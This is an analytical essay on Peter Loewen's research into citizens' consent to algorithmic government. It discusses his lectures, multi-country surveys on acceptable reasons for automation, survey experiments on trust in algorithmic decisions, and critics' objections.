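# Peter Loewen on public attitudes to AI and on AI in democratic government

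## Peter Loewen's work and the argument that automated government needs citizens' consent

Peter Loewen is a political scientist who studies how citizens and politicians make decisions and how governments cope with new technology. He joined the University of Toronto in 2010 and later directed its Munk School of Global Affairs and Public Policy and a survey group called the Policy, Elections and Representation Lab, according to the University of Hong Kong's biography, *Professor Peter J. LOEWEN*. He was also an associate director of the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a Toronto centre for research on technology and society. Cornell University then appointed him to a five-year term as dean of its College of Arts and Sciences, as WHCU's *Cornell appoints new dean to College of Arts and Sciences* reported. He was still dean in early 2026, when The Cornell Daily Sun's *Disagreements Are ‘At The Heart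 of a Healthy University’* (2026) covered his new course on disagreement.

Most of Loewen's research on AI is joint work, and his collaborators have included the sociologist Bart Bonikowski and Benjamin Stevens. The first surveys were conducted in Canada, the United States and Australia in 2018, and a second round covered fifteen European countries in the spring of 2020. A Canadian survey in 2019 covered automation and people's own jobs. In October and November 2023, the Toronto lab and the Schwartz Reisman Institute surveyed people in 21 countries and 12 languages and received nearly 24,000 responses, according to the institute's *New SRI/PEARL survey now published, reveals worldwide public opinion about AI*. Loewen led that project, and the institute published its report as *Global Public Opinion on Artificial Intelligence (GPO-AI)* (2024). More recent work compares Democrats' and Republicans'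 attitudes to AI and to offshoring. Much of this research is based on the view that officials in a democracy should not automate decisions on a large scale unless citizens agree to it.

Algorithmic government means public bodies using algorithms or AI to make all or a major part of decisions that officials used to make. For example, a tax official can read returns and pick out suspicious ones to audit. A computer can instead score every return by how closely it resembles past returns that hid income, then either send the highest-scoring returns straight to audit or give an official the list. Programmers may write the scoring rules themselves, or the computer may derive them from old cases, which is called machine learning. With machine learning, it may be impossible to say exactly why a return scored high.

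To learn what citizens think of such a change, Loewen's team often runs survey experiments, which randomly assign respondents to read different texts. Half might read that an official chose which tax returns to audit, and half that a computer did. Everyone then answers the same question about whether the choice was fair. Because the assignment is random, a gap between the two groups comes from the text and not from age, income or party. However, the respondents are judging a paragraph on a screen and don't face an audit themselves.

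### The case for automating, and its limits

Loewen set out the argument at length for Canadian public servants in a lecture and panel in late 2021, which the Canada School of Public Service, their training body, later posted online as *Citizen Consent and the Use of AI in Government* (2022). He said he favoured more automation. In his view, governments leave people to make the same decisions over and over when machines might make them faster, more consistently and perhaps with less bias, and he gave four reasons to reconsider.

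Loewen said that the state keeps growing more complex because each year's laws and programmes are added to the existing ones. He argued that complex organisations should at some stage look for simplicity, and that automation may be one way to get it. He was not complaining about inefficiency. This argument seems the weakest of his reasons, because a department must buy, maintain and audit the software, which also adds complexity. Whether automation simplifies anything depends on what it replaces.

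He was more convincing about the weaknesses of human decision-makers. People are inconsistent and biased, and they lose sight of a policy's purpose, but they are good at judgement. Loewen would therefore divide up an official's caseload, automating the routine decisions and leaving people more time for those that depend on judgement or morality. That works only if someone can tell a routine case from a hard one before looking at it closely, a problem the lecture did not solve.

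His best example came from the legal scholar Daniel Ho. American veterans who object to their benefit award can appeal to a human judge, but so many do that each appeal gets about five minutes. Loewen concluded that a procedure can look fair and still produce bad decisions, perhaps worse than a machine's. More judges would allow more time per case, but Loewen said that people decide inconsistently even when they have enough time. He called the research on this "relatively clear" but gave no figures.

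The remaining reason was that nobody designed the state to learn. Officials who move straight from one case to the next seldom find out how their decisions turned out, so they have little chance to correct their assumptions. A computer system that links each decision to its result could in principle do better.

Loewen set five limits against all this, including supervision, implementation and explainability. Supervision gets harder when machines make many decisions quickly. Implementation is hard for any large government because its whole workforce has to make new tools part of its daily routine. Explainability matters because citizens reasonably want reasons for officials' decisions, and an official cannot give reasons for a black box's result.

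The principal-agent problem predates computers. A principal, such as a minister, gives a task to an agent, such as an official, because the minister has no time to do it. The minister has no time to supervise the work either, so a gap opens between what the minister wanted and what the official does. Loewen thought algorithms might make this worse if the way they make decisions changes without anyone being able to see it. Suppose a minister wants tax audits to catch serious fraud, and the audit system learns which returns most often lead to a penalty. It might end up targeting small mistakes by people who cannot afford an accountant, and it could be years before anyone at the top noticed.

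The case for automating conflicts here with the limits on it. Loewen wants a state that learns, but the systems that learn are the hardest to supervise and explain. A fixed formula for ranking tax returns is easy to defend in public but doesn't learn. A department could recover some control by freezing a trained system between reviews, though the system would then learn more slowly. Loewen did not discuss this trade-off. He went on to the fifth limit, consent, which he thought the most important.

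### Why consent comes first

Loewen uses "citizen consent" to mean that government should do only what citizens would accept, and perhaps only what they would accept on reflection. A survey records what people think on first hearing about an algorithm, but they might think differently after a weekend of study. In the discussion after the lecture, Loewen said that it made no sense just to poll people, despite his own professional interest in polling, and raised the idea of standing panels of informed citizens. His surveys are therefore good evidence of the resistance a government would meet, but weaker evidence of what it may legitimately do.

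Loewen's general case for consent rests on how democracies work. In his view, citizens are poor supervisors of any single decision, but over time they can rein in governments that go too far and push governments that do too little, and he credits democracy's success to that. In the abstract of a Toronto seminar on the same research, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Four barriers to algorithmic government*, he assumed that institutions need citizens' support for the way they make decisions to be legitimate. A sceptic could reject that assumption. Governments already use algorithms to some degree when they lend to small businesses, as Loewen pointed out, and it is hard to say when citizens agreed to that.

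His other answer is tactical. He asked the public servants to suppose that most citizens do not care about algorithms in government but that 10, 15 or 20 percent care deeply. Such a group can stir up wider opposition. It is also what political scientists call an issue public, a set of people defined by the issue they care about, and Loewen thinks a government has to build lasting consent out of many such publics, each on its own terms. Hostile publicity can also slow a department's work for a long time and sometimes stop good programmes altogether. In the Canada School of Public Service's *Helping Governments Meet Future Challenges* (2022), he made a similar argument about larger problems, saying that a government can keep its attention and money on something like a pandemic only while citizens agree that it is a priority.

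This is a good practical reason for a minister to listen to a committed minority. It does not show that the minority is right, and it would apply equally to a determined group with a bad cause.

Consent to algorithms is also unusual because it mostly concerns how a government acts, whereas people usually argue about what it does. Loewen used the example of speeding. Canadian police stop perhaps one speeding car in several thousand, and the driver pays a few hundred dollars. With cameras that read licence plates, the police could instead send every speeder a small fine. Loewen argued that many people who think others drive too fast would still resent this, because it breaks an unwritten bargain about how the police enforce that law. Nobody claims a similar bargain for cheating on income support. If he is right, officials learn little from a general yes or no to "algorithms in government" and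 need to know what citizens expect of each programme.

He also thinks government has a stricter duty than a company to justify its decisions. If General Motors recommends one car over another, it need not explain why. If an agency puts an applicant into one support programme and not another, the applicant may feel entitled to know the reason. People who appeal a decision about unemployment benefits also expect another person to hear them, and they see the outcome as more legitimate when one does. Loewen does not apply this to everything the state does, since people don't mind whether a person or a machine pays its invoices. The contrast with business is also less sharp than the car example suggests, because a bank that turns down a mortgage application is doing something much closer to what the agency does.

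The stricter duty may actually make government the easier place to use AI. A decision in a ministry already passes through a documented chain, from an analyst up to a deputy minister (the department's top civil servant), who gives the minister a few options. Loewen argued that an algorithm could be used at one stage of that chain while a person at the end remained responsible for the decision and for how the department reached it.

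### Wendy Wong's objections

Wendy Wong, a political scientist then also at Toronto, replied to the lecture at the same Canada School of Public Service event. Wong agreed with much of it but doubted that machines would cure human failings, since imperfect people build imperfect algorithms. The usual demands for transparency and accountability work well enough for older kinds of automation, but with machine learning, people often discover mistakes only afterwards, and the system may have been right for the wrong reason all along. Wong described an image-recognition program that identified a certain fish very reliably by detecting fingers, because people in the training photographs were usually holding the fish up.

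Scale makes this worse, because a faulty system harms everyone it processes, not just the people whose files one careless official handles. Wong pointed to the Netherlands, where errors in automated decisions about welfare led the authorities to penalise thousands or tens of thousands of people before anyone corrected the errors. This is the most serious objection to Loewen's case, because the consistency he values in a machine also spreads its errors. In Loewen's defence, one bad rule may be easier to find and fix than the individual quirks of a thousand officials, but someone has to look for it, and Loewen himself had listed supervision among the limits. He also conceded that official tools for assessing an algorithm's impact can detect bias only between groups that somebody thought to compare.

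Wong also warned of automation bias, the habit of deferring too readily to a machine's answer. Loewen had just reported experiments in which citizens trusted algorithms less than people, and Wong acknowledged the tension. Both could be true, because officials may defer to a score on their screen while citizens who read about that score may distrust it. If so, having a human make the final decision is less of a safeguard than Loewen hoped.

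Wong set a higher standard for consent than Loewen did, arguing that it should be explicit and informed, unlike clicking "accept" on terms that nobody reads. For that, people need enough data literacy to understand what the state collects and what it does with it. Wong also gave a different reason for heeding minorities. Loewen had stressed the trouble they can cause, whereas Wong was concerned that the people most exposed to harm from automated decisions may be the least able to resist them. This is a reason to protect a group even if it could never stall a programme.

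Near the end, the moderator asked Wong and Loewen whether algorithmic government was inevitable. Wong called it a choice and said the government should evaluate the technology and inform people about it without promoting it. Loewen agreed that nothing was inevitable but thought governments should "get in and swim". This difference affects how one reads Loewen's research, because he describes citizens' reluctance as a set of barriers to overcome, whereas on Wong's view the public could understand the proposal and reasonably reject it.

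### Later statements

Some months later, in the closing lecture of the same series, the Canada School of Public Service's *AI Lessons and Predictions for Government* (2022), Loewen said more about the human side of public service. He borrowed an example from the philosopher Avishai Margalit's *The Decent Society*, in which aid workers in a famine either hand out bread from a truck or throw it on the ground. Everyone eats in both cases, but throwing the bread humiliates people. Loewen feared that citizens who already meet indifference from government would meet more of it from algorithms, and he wanted public servants to guard against that.

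Loewen also returned to the veterans example and revised it. He now said that the judges' awards bore no statistical relation to the veterans' conditions as properly measured, which strengthens the case against the hearings. But he added that a very large share of veterans would still rather have the hearing, because people like to be heard by people. He proposed a mixture in which a computer gives the judge the average award for such a case and the judge goes somewhat above or below it.

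He also took up an argument from the political scientist Henry Farrell that AI will widen the gap between democracies and autocracies. Autocrats hear little honest criticism, so the biases in their systems go uncorrected. Democracies invite people to complain, which makes them slow but self-correcting. On this view, seeking citizens' consent is also a way to find errors. The Dutch case shows how slow the correction can be, even in a democracy with courts and a free press.

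Loewen still thought that democratic public services were unusually ready for AI, because they already pass problems through fixed steps to a person who must answer for the result. But in the discussion that followed, he said something was wrong with how Canada's federal government buys large technology systems, and mentioned Phoenix, its failed payroll software. That is a reason to doubt that automation will make the state simpler.

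Loewen saw privacy as the other thing holding governments back. During the pandemic, Canada had adopted a contact-tracing app that protected privacy so thoroughly that he considered it useless, and no political leader had tried to argue for a better one. He said people's daily behaviour shows that they are willing to trade personal data for something useful. But much of that behaviour consists of clicking "accept", which Wong had dismissed as meaningless. Loewen's case is better where he asks leaders to argue publicly for the trade, since citizens could then reject it.

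He has since discussed elections in *This Is Not Real*, a University of Toronto podcast episode from his time at the Munk School. He said that voters dislike thinking they may be talking to a machine, and that it is probably far worse not to know whether the campaign is behind the machine, because their unease then turns into a sense of corruption.

As dean at Cornell, Loewen has argued that fairness is crucial to how the public sees AI in government, and that human decisions are often arbitrary and biased, according to the Cornell Chronicle's *Optimism about AI lowest in US, says A&S dean*. In 2021 he had told public servants that citizens did not strongly support any single set of justifications for automation. Putting fairness first is more definite advice, and its value depends on how many citizens, and which ones, accept fairness as a reason to automate.

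## Which reasons for algorithmic government citizens accept

A government can give citizens many reasons for automating decisions, from lower costs to less biased officials. In *Why do citizens support algorithmic government?*, Sidhu, Magistro and colleagues (2024) asked people in 16 countries which of eight of these reasons they found acceptable. Loewen, a co-author, had explained the thinking behind the question in a 2021 lecture for the Canada School of Public Service. He said that politics is often about giving and accepting reasons, so a policy gains support with each reason that people accept.

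The team combined 1,876 complete responses from its 2019 Canadian survey with 15,035 from its European survey of spring 2020, for a total of 16,911. The Canadian survey was also the basis for the Public Policy Forum's *Automation, AI and Anxiety* (2019). Quotas kept the samples close to each population in age, gender and region, and in Europe also in education. But the respondents came from online panels, so the surveys probably missed many people who avoid computers, and those people may well dislike algorithms too.

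Respondents read a short explanation of algorithms, with examples such as deciding who gets priority in a hospital waiting room. They then marked each reason as acceptable or unacceptable, or said they were not sure.

Five of the reasons concern efficiency:

- to reduce the time it takes to make decisions
- to make better use of government money
- to reduce fraud against the government
- to reduce the number of officials
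- to reduce the costs of government

The other three concern fairness:

- to stop a recipient's gender, ethnicity or wealth from influencing decisions
- to stop officials' biases from influencing decisions
- to make decisions more consistent and less "random"

All eight are reasons in favour, and the introductory text mentioned no risks. Loewen said in the same lecture that reasons against a policy carry much more weight with people than reasons for it. If so, the number of reasons people accept will overstate how much support a real proposal would have once opponents had argued against it.

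The eight reasons do not divide clearly into efficiency and fairness. Sidhu and colleagues report Cronbach's alpha, which measures on a scale from 0 to 1 how closely the answers to a set of questions go together. It is 0.88 for all eight reasons, 0.82 for efficiency and 0.72 for fairness. Alpha tends to rise with the number of questions, so it is better to compare the average correlation between two answers, which can be calculated from alpha. This is about 0.48 for all eight reasons, 0.48 for efficiency and 0.46 for fairness. Accepting "lower costs" therefore goes with accepting "less bias" about as closely as it goes with accepting "faster decisions". Loewen's Canadian figures fit this. About 60 percent of Canadians accepted most reasons of both kinds and about 20 percent accepted most of neither, which leaves few people who favoured one kind only. The case for separating efficiency from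 fairness is that left-wing and right-wing respondents lean towards different reasons.

### How many reasons people accept

Respondents accepted an average of 4.44 of the eight reasons. A majority, 55.6 percent, accepted at least five, including 19 percent who accepted all eight. Another 19 percent accepted none. Sixty-four percent accepted reducing fraud as a reason. Saving time was the only reason that less than a majority accepted, at 47 percent.

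All three fairness reasons had majority support, but so did four of the five efficiency reasons. These figures only moderately support Loewen's later emphasis on fairness. They show that most people accept fairness as a reason to automate, but not that it persuades more people than catching fraud does.

How divided the public looks also depends on how many reasons a person must accept to count as supportive. In the same data, 81 percent accepted at least one. Sidhu and colleagues suggest that one reason might be enough to win someone's support, in which case the 55.6 percent figure is too pessimistic. But a person might also accept six reasons and still oppose automation because of one strong objection.

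The team counted "not sure" as not acceptable. This is a cautious choice, but it means the 19 percent who accepted none of the reasons include people with no opinion as well as firm opponents. When the team instead gave "not sure" a middle value, the links with age, income and politics stayed much the same. This supports the findings about who accepts more reasons, but it doesn't show how many of the 19 percent were opponents.

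If people had judged each reason independently at the average rate of acceptance, only about 1 percent would have accepted all eight, and almost nobody would have accepted none. Sidhu and colleagues read the much larger clusters at both ends as polarisation. The clusters may partly reflect haste, since someone rushing through a survey can tick the same column all the way down, and when all eight reasons are favourable, this looks the same as conviction. Including one or two bad reasons, such as making decisions harder to appeal, would have helped to identify people who weren't reading the list.

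### Age, income and education

The team then ran a regression, which estimates how much the answers differ between, for example, older and younger people who are alike in the other characteristics measured. They divided the number of accepted reasons by eight to get a score from 0 to 1, so multiplying an effect by eight converts it back to a number of reasons.

| Comparison | Difference in score | Difference in reasons, out of eight |
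|---|---|---|
| Oldest respondent compared with youngest | +0.15 | +1.2 |
| High education compared with low | +0.08 | +0.6 |
| Low income compared with high | −0.08 | −0.6 |
| Women compared with men | −0.04 | −0.3 |

These differences are modest. The largest is between the youngest and oldest people, so people 20 years apart would typically differ by perhaps a third of a reason. The differences are also only correlations, since the study was not an experiment.

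The age result is surprising because Sidhu and colleagues cite a Dutch survey in which older people thought automated decisions less useful and more risky. Loewen suggested in his lecture that older people may know less about the drawbacks of algorithms. The article, however, suggests that education raises support because educated people understand the technology better, and it recommends public education campaigns. Knowledge would lower support in the first explanation and raise it in the second. Both could be true if schooling teaches people about the benefits and daily use teaches them about the harms. But the regression had no measure of what respondents knew about algorithms, so it provides little support for a campaign.

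Income matters more for consent. Loewen asked his audience to consider how often people on low incomes deal with government decisions. They apply for benefits and housing, and an error can cost them a month's rent. Their reluctance may come from experience that better-off respondents lack, and the support of a majority consisting mostly of people who seldom need the state would be a poor substitute for their agreement. Wendy Wong has a similar worry about the people most exposed to harm.

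### Left, right and populism

Respondents' left-right position had no detectable effect on the total number of reasons they accepted. But right-wing respondents accepted more efficiency reasons and fewer fairness reasons than left-wing respondents did.

Two respondents can have the same overall score but accept different kinds of reasons. Suppose one respondent accepts four of the five efficiency reasons and one of the three fairness reasons. The overall score is five out of eight, or 0.625, with 0.8 for efficiency and 0.33 for fairness. A second respondent who accepts two efficiency reasons and all three fairness reasons also scores 0.625 overall, but with 0.4 for efficiency and 1.0 for fairness.

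Hasty answering cannot easily explain this result. People who give the same answer eight times get the same score on both scales, so their answers would reduce any difference between left and right.

Populism is harder to interpret because Loewen's lecture and the article differ. In the lecture, Loewen said that people with stronger populist views were more likely to accept efficiency reasons and no more likely to accept fairness reasons. In the article, populism makes no detectable difference to the total number of reasons people accept, and people with anti-elite attitudes accept fewer fairness reasons. Populists lean towards efficiency in both versions, but the lecture's findings would make them possible allies for a government that wants to automate to save money, while the article's would mean that they mainly resist fairness arguments. The change may have arisen because the statistical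 models differed and the team had to reconcile populism questions that were not identical in the two surveys. The published version deserves more weight.

Sidhu and colleagues suggest that populists may care less about whether government is fair, especially to minorities. Another possibility is that people who distrust elites do not believe an algorithm chosen by those elites would be unbiased, even though they might strongly want government to be fair.

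The analysis also left out who was in power. DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel argue in *Ad Machina* that people in a polarised society may see AI as less partisan than politicians, but they expect people to prefer their own party's politicians to an algorithm. If so, a right-wing voter's view of automation might change after an election even if their ideology did not. The left-right division also may not extend to other questions about AI. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a seven-country study, ideology did not predict support for regulating AI.

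### Differences between countries

The share of people who accepted at least five reasons ranged from 44.3 percent in France to 67.2 percent in Italy. It was also below half in Denmark, Norway and French-speaking Belgium. Danes were the most likely to accept none of the reasons, at 27.3 percent, and Canadians the least likely, at 9.4 percent. The Canadian survey took place almost a year earlier, before the pandemic, and used a different supplier of respondents, so differences in national opinion may not fully explain the contrast with Canada.

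Sidhu and colleagues estimate that only about 2 percent of the variance in scores lies between countries. They also conclude that individual characteristics such as age and education explain most of the differences between countries, but this does not follow from the estimate. If France and Italy had the same mix of ages, incomes and schooling, and Italians liked algorithms more, people within each country could still disagree so much that the gap between the countries made up only 2 percent of the total variance.

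One could test the second claim by comparing the gaps between countries before and after adjusting for individual characteristics. A large change is unlikely given the estimated effects. For example, raising a country's average age by five years would add less than a tenth of a reason to its score.

The 2 percent of variance that lies between countries is also less trivial than it sounds. Judging from the alpha figures, scores had a standard deviation of roughly three reasons, so a typical country sits about 0.4 of a reason above or below the average. That is slightly more than the difference between women and men. Nationality is still a poor guide to a person's answers, but it does not follow that national history or institutions are irrelevant.

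### A reason is not a use

Someone who accepts reducing fraud as a good reason to use algorithms may still object to a particular system, such as a program that scans the bank accounts of everyone on disability benefit. The European respondents were also judging something largely hypothetical, because EU law restricts decisions about individuals that rely solely on automated processing. The team worded its introduction to reflect this.

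Americans' views of a commercial algorithm's usefulness and its fairness differed widely. In a survey by the Pew Research Center (2018), 54 percent thought that a personal finance score would help businesses find new customers, but only 32 percent thought it fair to consumers, and 68 percent found it unacceptable. Racial differences also varied with the algorithm's use, so a single measure of support for "fair algorithms" would miss them. According to Sidhu and colleagues, who cite the same survey, 45 percent of Black respondents and 25 percent of white respondents thought the finance score fair, but 61 percent of Black respondents and 49 percent of white respondents thought scores that predict whether someone will commit a crime were unfair.

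People may also accept a goal without believing that an algorithm will achieve it. In a 2019 European survey that the article cites, 27 percent associated algorithms with efficient decisions and only 11 percent with fair ones. A government that puts fairness first therefore has to show that the algorithm is fair as well as that fairness is desirable.

Studies find that public acceptance of algorithms in government varies widely by use. In the experiment *What Do People Want From Algorithms?*, participants judged proposals whose features varied, and the policy area mattered most for whether they found a proposal fair and acceptable. Magistro, Loewen and colleagues later set out a research design, *Automation and AI Research Project*, that proposed asking about uses such as rerouting traffic, matching job seekers with vacancies and assessing taxes. They cited earlier findings that people favour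 AI for traffic and customer service more than for justice or medical diagnosis. People may also be less willing to accept AI for more political tasks, since König (2023), in *Citizen conceptions of democracy and support for artificial intelligence in government*, found Germans sceptical overall about AI in politics.

### Fitting the reasons to the audience

Given these political differences, Sidhu and colleagues suggest that governments could tailor their communication to each ideological group's values, which would mean telling right-wing audiences about savings and left-wing audiences about bias.

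Every respondent saw all eight reasons, so the survey did not test whether hearing only the favoured ones would change anyone's mind. Experiments with related messages provide little evidence that it would. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review, reports that in Belgium in 2023, general information about ethical AI had little effect on citizens' trust or their support for a policy. Privacy concerns and existing trust in government were better predictors. A message aimed at one ideological group might do better than general information, but it would have to overcome the same prior attitudes.

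Support won by mentioning only savings might also be fragile, because people may hear about the risks from someone else. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, ran an experiment with about 1,200 people in Britain, using descriptions of tax administration, welfare benefits and bail decisions. Some participants read how officials do the work, and others read how AI could do it and what the benefits would be. Reading about the benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, but it also strengthened people's feeling that they were losing control. Other participants read about the same benefits and then about one risk, which was either that government would come to depend on the system, that its decisions would be hard to challenge, or that nobody could see how it worked. Their trust fell below that of people who had read about officials,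 and between 65.6 and 70.5 percent of them wanted the state to use less AI. A text that also described safeguards might have produced a milder reaction.

A government can tailor its reasons to an audience without manipulating it. A minister who tells a business audience about costs and a civil rights group about bias may be telling both the truth, and people reasonably want to hear about what concerns them. Tailoring becomes a way of managing opinion when the government hides the real reason for its decision from one group. Citizens who hear only about bias have not consented to staff cuts, and a system bought to cut staff will probably differ from one built to remove bias, for example in how many people remain to hear appeals.

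Loewen's idea of standing citizen panels would make this harder, because officials would have to present their case to a mixed group. The members who care most about fairness would also hear how many jobs the department planned to cut.

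## How citizens judge decisions made by algorithms, and how governments might earn consent

People who accept a reason for automating decisions may still object when an algorithm makes one. Loewen's team studied this in two sets of experiments, one on proposed changes to Canadian government programmes and the other on a life-and-death choice in a hospital. The only public account of either appears to be Loewen's 2021 lecture for the Canada School of Public Service. He said the team would release the data at some point but gave no effect sizes, and the team's 2024 article on reasons for automation omits both sets. The available evidence therefore shows which way opinion moved but not by how much.

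### Changes to immigration, loans and tax audits

In the Canadian experiment, the team told respondents how officials select immigrants, approve small business loans and choose tax returns to audit. In each case a person makes the final decision. The team then described several possible changes meant to help that person decide, all of which kept the person in the process. In all three areas, respondents supported every change less than they supported the present system.

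Loewen attributed this to status quo bias, a preference for the present arrangement simply because it exists. His immigration chart allows other explanations. It compares no change with three options, labelled as an algorithm questionnaire, a higher score and a lottery. Loewen did not explain the labels, but a lottery picks people by chance, and a higher score may just mean a stricter pass mark in the points system Canada already uses for many economic immigrants. Neither of these options needs an algorithm in the usual sense.

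If respondents disliked all three, they may have been rejecting any change or objecting to each for a different reason. A lottery ignores merit, for example, and a stricter pass mark keeps out people who would qualify today. If respondents particularly disliked algorithms, they would support the algorithm less than the other two changes, but Loewen did not make that comparison.

Preferring the present system does not prove bias either. By Loewen's own definition, people with status quo bias favour whichever option they are told is current. One could test for this by telling half the respondents that the algorithm has been in use for years and that officials want to go back to the old method. Loewen described no such test, and without one we can't rule out that respondents simply thought the present system was better, or that known faults were safer than unknown ones. In his closing lecture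 for the Canada School of Public Service, he said that citizens prefer the present method "almost as a matter of habit" to ways that might be better. But the respondents had little way of knowing whether the changes would be improvements.

Bambauer and Risch (2022), in *Worse Than Human?*, came closer to a proper test. They varied whether a person or an algorithm had the job at the start, and respondents tended to stick with whichever it was. This supports Loewen's account of the psychology but raises a problem for his idea of consent. If people favour whatever is in place, a government could install an algorithm without asking anyone and find a few years later that most citizens preferred it, but their support would be poor evidence that they would have agreed beforehand.

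### One surgeon and six patients

The second set of experiments used a short story about a hospital. Some respondents read that an administrator decides which surgeon treats which patient, and others that an algorithm does this automatically. Five new patients arrive while a surgeon is treating someone critically ill. The surgeon can stay and save the first patient or move and save the five, and whoever is left untreated dies. Respondents then read which option the administrator or algorithm chose.

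Each respondent read one of four versions of the story, chosen at random, in which either the algorithm or the administrator decided to move the surgeon or keep the surgeon in place. Comparing everyone who read about the algorithm with everyone who read about the administrator shows the effect of the decision-maker, and comparing respondents by whether the surgeon moved shows the effect of the choice. Philosophers call moving the surgeon the utilitarian choice, because it aims to save the most lives. Keeping the surgeon in place is the deontological choice, because it puts a duty to the first patient above the number of lives saved.

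The team looked at whether respondents agreed with the decision, whether they would trust the same decision-maker with similar decisions in future, and whether agreeing affected that trust. Loewen reported results on the last question only for Europe.

| Sample and outcome | Effect of moving the surgeon | Effect of an algorithm deciding |
|---|---|---|
| Canada, US and Australia (2018): agreement | Higher | Lower |
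| Canada, US and Australia (2018): future trust | None | Lower |
| Europe (2020): agreement | Higher | Lower |
| Europe (2020): future trust | Small | Lower |
| Europe (2020): future trust among those who agreed | Not reported | Lower |

In the English-speaking countries, the choice affected whether people agreed with the decision but not whether they would trust the decision-maker again. People were less likely to agree with the algorithm or to trust it again, whichever choice it made.

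Among Europeans who agreed with the decision, random assignment no longer guarantees that the two groups are alike. Fewer people agreed with the algorithm, so those who did were probably friendlier to technology than those who agreed with the administrator. That should have raised their trust in the algorithm, but it was still lower than the other group's trust in the administrator, which makes the finding more convincing.

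### Does performance matter?

Loewen concluded that trust in algorithms develops independently of how well they perform. The hospital story can't show this, because respondents learn nothing about how often the algorithm is right or how its record compares with the administrator's. They know exactly who will die in each case, and people can defend either choice, so neither is a mistake. The team found that varying this moral choice made little difference to trust, but varying the share of patients who survived under each decision-maker might have made a large difference.

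He also said that people forgive algorithms less than they forgive humans, because they give a well-meaning person the benefit of the doubt. To test that, an experiment has to measure trust before and after revealing an error. The team asked about trust only after the decision, so respondents may have distrusted the algorithm from the start.

In a review of other researchers' work on reactions to errors, Sidhu, Loewen and colleagues tentatively suggest that people may start out no more wary of an algorithm than of a person, but give its advice much less weight once they have seen it make a mistake. This supports Loewen's claim about forgiveness but contradicts his claim about performance, since an error is a failure of performance. The review also cites an experiment in which people trusted an algorithm more when they knew it was more accurate.

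Some evidence supports him. Schiff, Schiff and colleagues, in *Institutional factors driving citizen perceptions of AI in government*, surveyed 4,200 Americans about AI in policing. Respondents were no more supportive when they read that an agency had the resources and expertise to use its tools well. The article also cites studies in which the performance of AI systems mattered much less to the public than researchers expected. Accuracy probably affects trust, but a department should not count on a good record to win public support.

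People may also judge algorithms unusually harshly in moral dilemmas. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022), in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*, found that people expect algorithms, more than humans, to maximise some measured outcome, and that they object to this when the decision involves a moral trade-off. That could explain why fewer people agreed when the algorithm moved the surgeon. It less obviously explains the result when the algorithm left the surgeon in place, unless readers assumed that it had reached that decision by calculation too.

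The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes a similar pattern. In four studies with over 2,600 participants, people trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, particularly when the AI gave utilitarian advice. The loss of trust may be smaller when governments use an algorithm to choose which tax returns to audit, because that seldom feels like a life-or-death decision.

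The story shows that copying a human decision is not enough to win acceptance. Chen and Xie (2026), in *The Alignment Target Problem*, point out that much research on aligning AI with human values takes what a person would do as the standard, although people do not always judge humans and machines alike. In Loewen's experiment, the algorithm met that standard by making the same choices as the administrator, yet fewer people agreed with it.

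### When people prefer the algorithm

Many people distrust or discount decisions made by algorithms, a tendency researchers call algorithm aversion. In a 2019 European survey that Sidhu and colleagues cite, 64 percent said they would rather have humans make decisions about them, and 16 percent preferred algorithms.

The same article describes experiments with the opposite result, known as algorithm appreciation. People were more likely to follow advice on subjects such as geopolitical events, the popularity of songs and romantic matches when they thought it came from an algorithm. These are mostly predictions that turn out right or wrong, whereas the surgeon's dilemma has no correct answer of that kind. Other studies in the review found that people trust algorithms more for tasks that seem objective.

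Bambauer and Risch also found that people often preferred an algorithm, especially when it offered them some benefit. Costs and benefits mattered even more than accuracy. The decisions ranged from whether the respondent won a small coffee-shop gift certificate to whether they had committed a violation, according to Brookings' *When do consumers prefer algorithmic versus human decisionmakers*. Governments can seldom offer such a clear benefit, since a faster tax audit, for example, doesn't benefit the person being audited.

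Preferences also depend on which human would otherwise decide. Sidhu and colleagues cite an American experiment on red-light cameras in which, after a prompt about the racial make-up of the local police, Black respondents supported automation more than white respondents did. Someone who expects an officer to be biased has a good reason to prefer a camera. The administrator in Loewen's story had no past or known prejudices, so respondents compared the algorithm with a rather favourable version of a human official.

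### Newer evidence on government AI

The British experiment by Wuttke and colleagues measured something different from Loewen's Canadian one, which helps explain why their results seem to conflict. Loewen's respondents rated a proposed change, while the British respondents rated government in general. In the British experiment, people who read about the benefits of AI trusted government more than people who read about officials doing the same work. One of the two trust questions asked whether government makes "quick and good decisions", so a text about AI speeding up routine work was likely to raise the score.

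The British team also asked whether people felt that they were losing control over important government decisions and that anonymous forces were making decisions that affected their lives. On a scale from 1 to 7, this feeling averaged 4.14 among people who read about officials. It was 0.36 higher among those who read only about the benefits of AI, and averaged between 5.36 and 5.43 among those who also read about a risk. People can evidently think that AI makes government more capable and still feel that it leaves them with less say, which Loewen's questions about agreement and trust would not have shown.

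Demand for AI was higher in Britain than the Canadian results might suggest. Among people who had read only about officials, 45.4 percent wanted the state to use more AI. The figure fell to 23 percent among those who had read about AI's benefits. Wuttke and colleagues interpret this drop as a sign that the scenario had already met most of the demand. Some people may also have liked the idea of more AI until they read a concrete description of it.

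In the American policing experiment, Schiff and colleagues varied whether a local sheriff or the FBI would use an AI tool, whether the tool would predict crime or detect misconduct by officers, and whether the agency had the capacity to use it properly. People clearly preferred the sheriff, and were more willing to pay taxes and share personal data for the sheriff's use of AI. The tool's purpose made no overall difference, although Democrats leaned modestly towards monitoring the police and Republicans towards predicting crime. People seem to judge government AI partly by how they already feel about the agency, and an experiment that describes an unnamed hospital cannot measure this.

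In American survey experiments, Raviv (2025), in *When do Citizens Resist Using AI Algorithms in Public Policy?*, found that citizens accept algorithms more readily in decisions designed to assist people. This suggests that algorithms in the Canadian study should have met less resistance for small business loans than for tax audits, yet respondents preferred the present system for both.

People also tend to want a human involved. Orbán and Stefkovics (2025), in *Trust in artificial intelligence*, asked 2,100 Hungarians about hypothetical decisions in medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and investment. Respondents trusted decisions more when a human was involved, except in investment. Hermstrüwer and Langenbach (2023), in *Fair Governance With Humans and Machines*, concluded that people can see algorithmic aids as fair when humans keep a high degree of control. Keeping a human in charge may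 reduce opposition, though Loewen's Canadian respondents still did not prefer a change under that condition.

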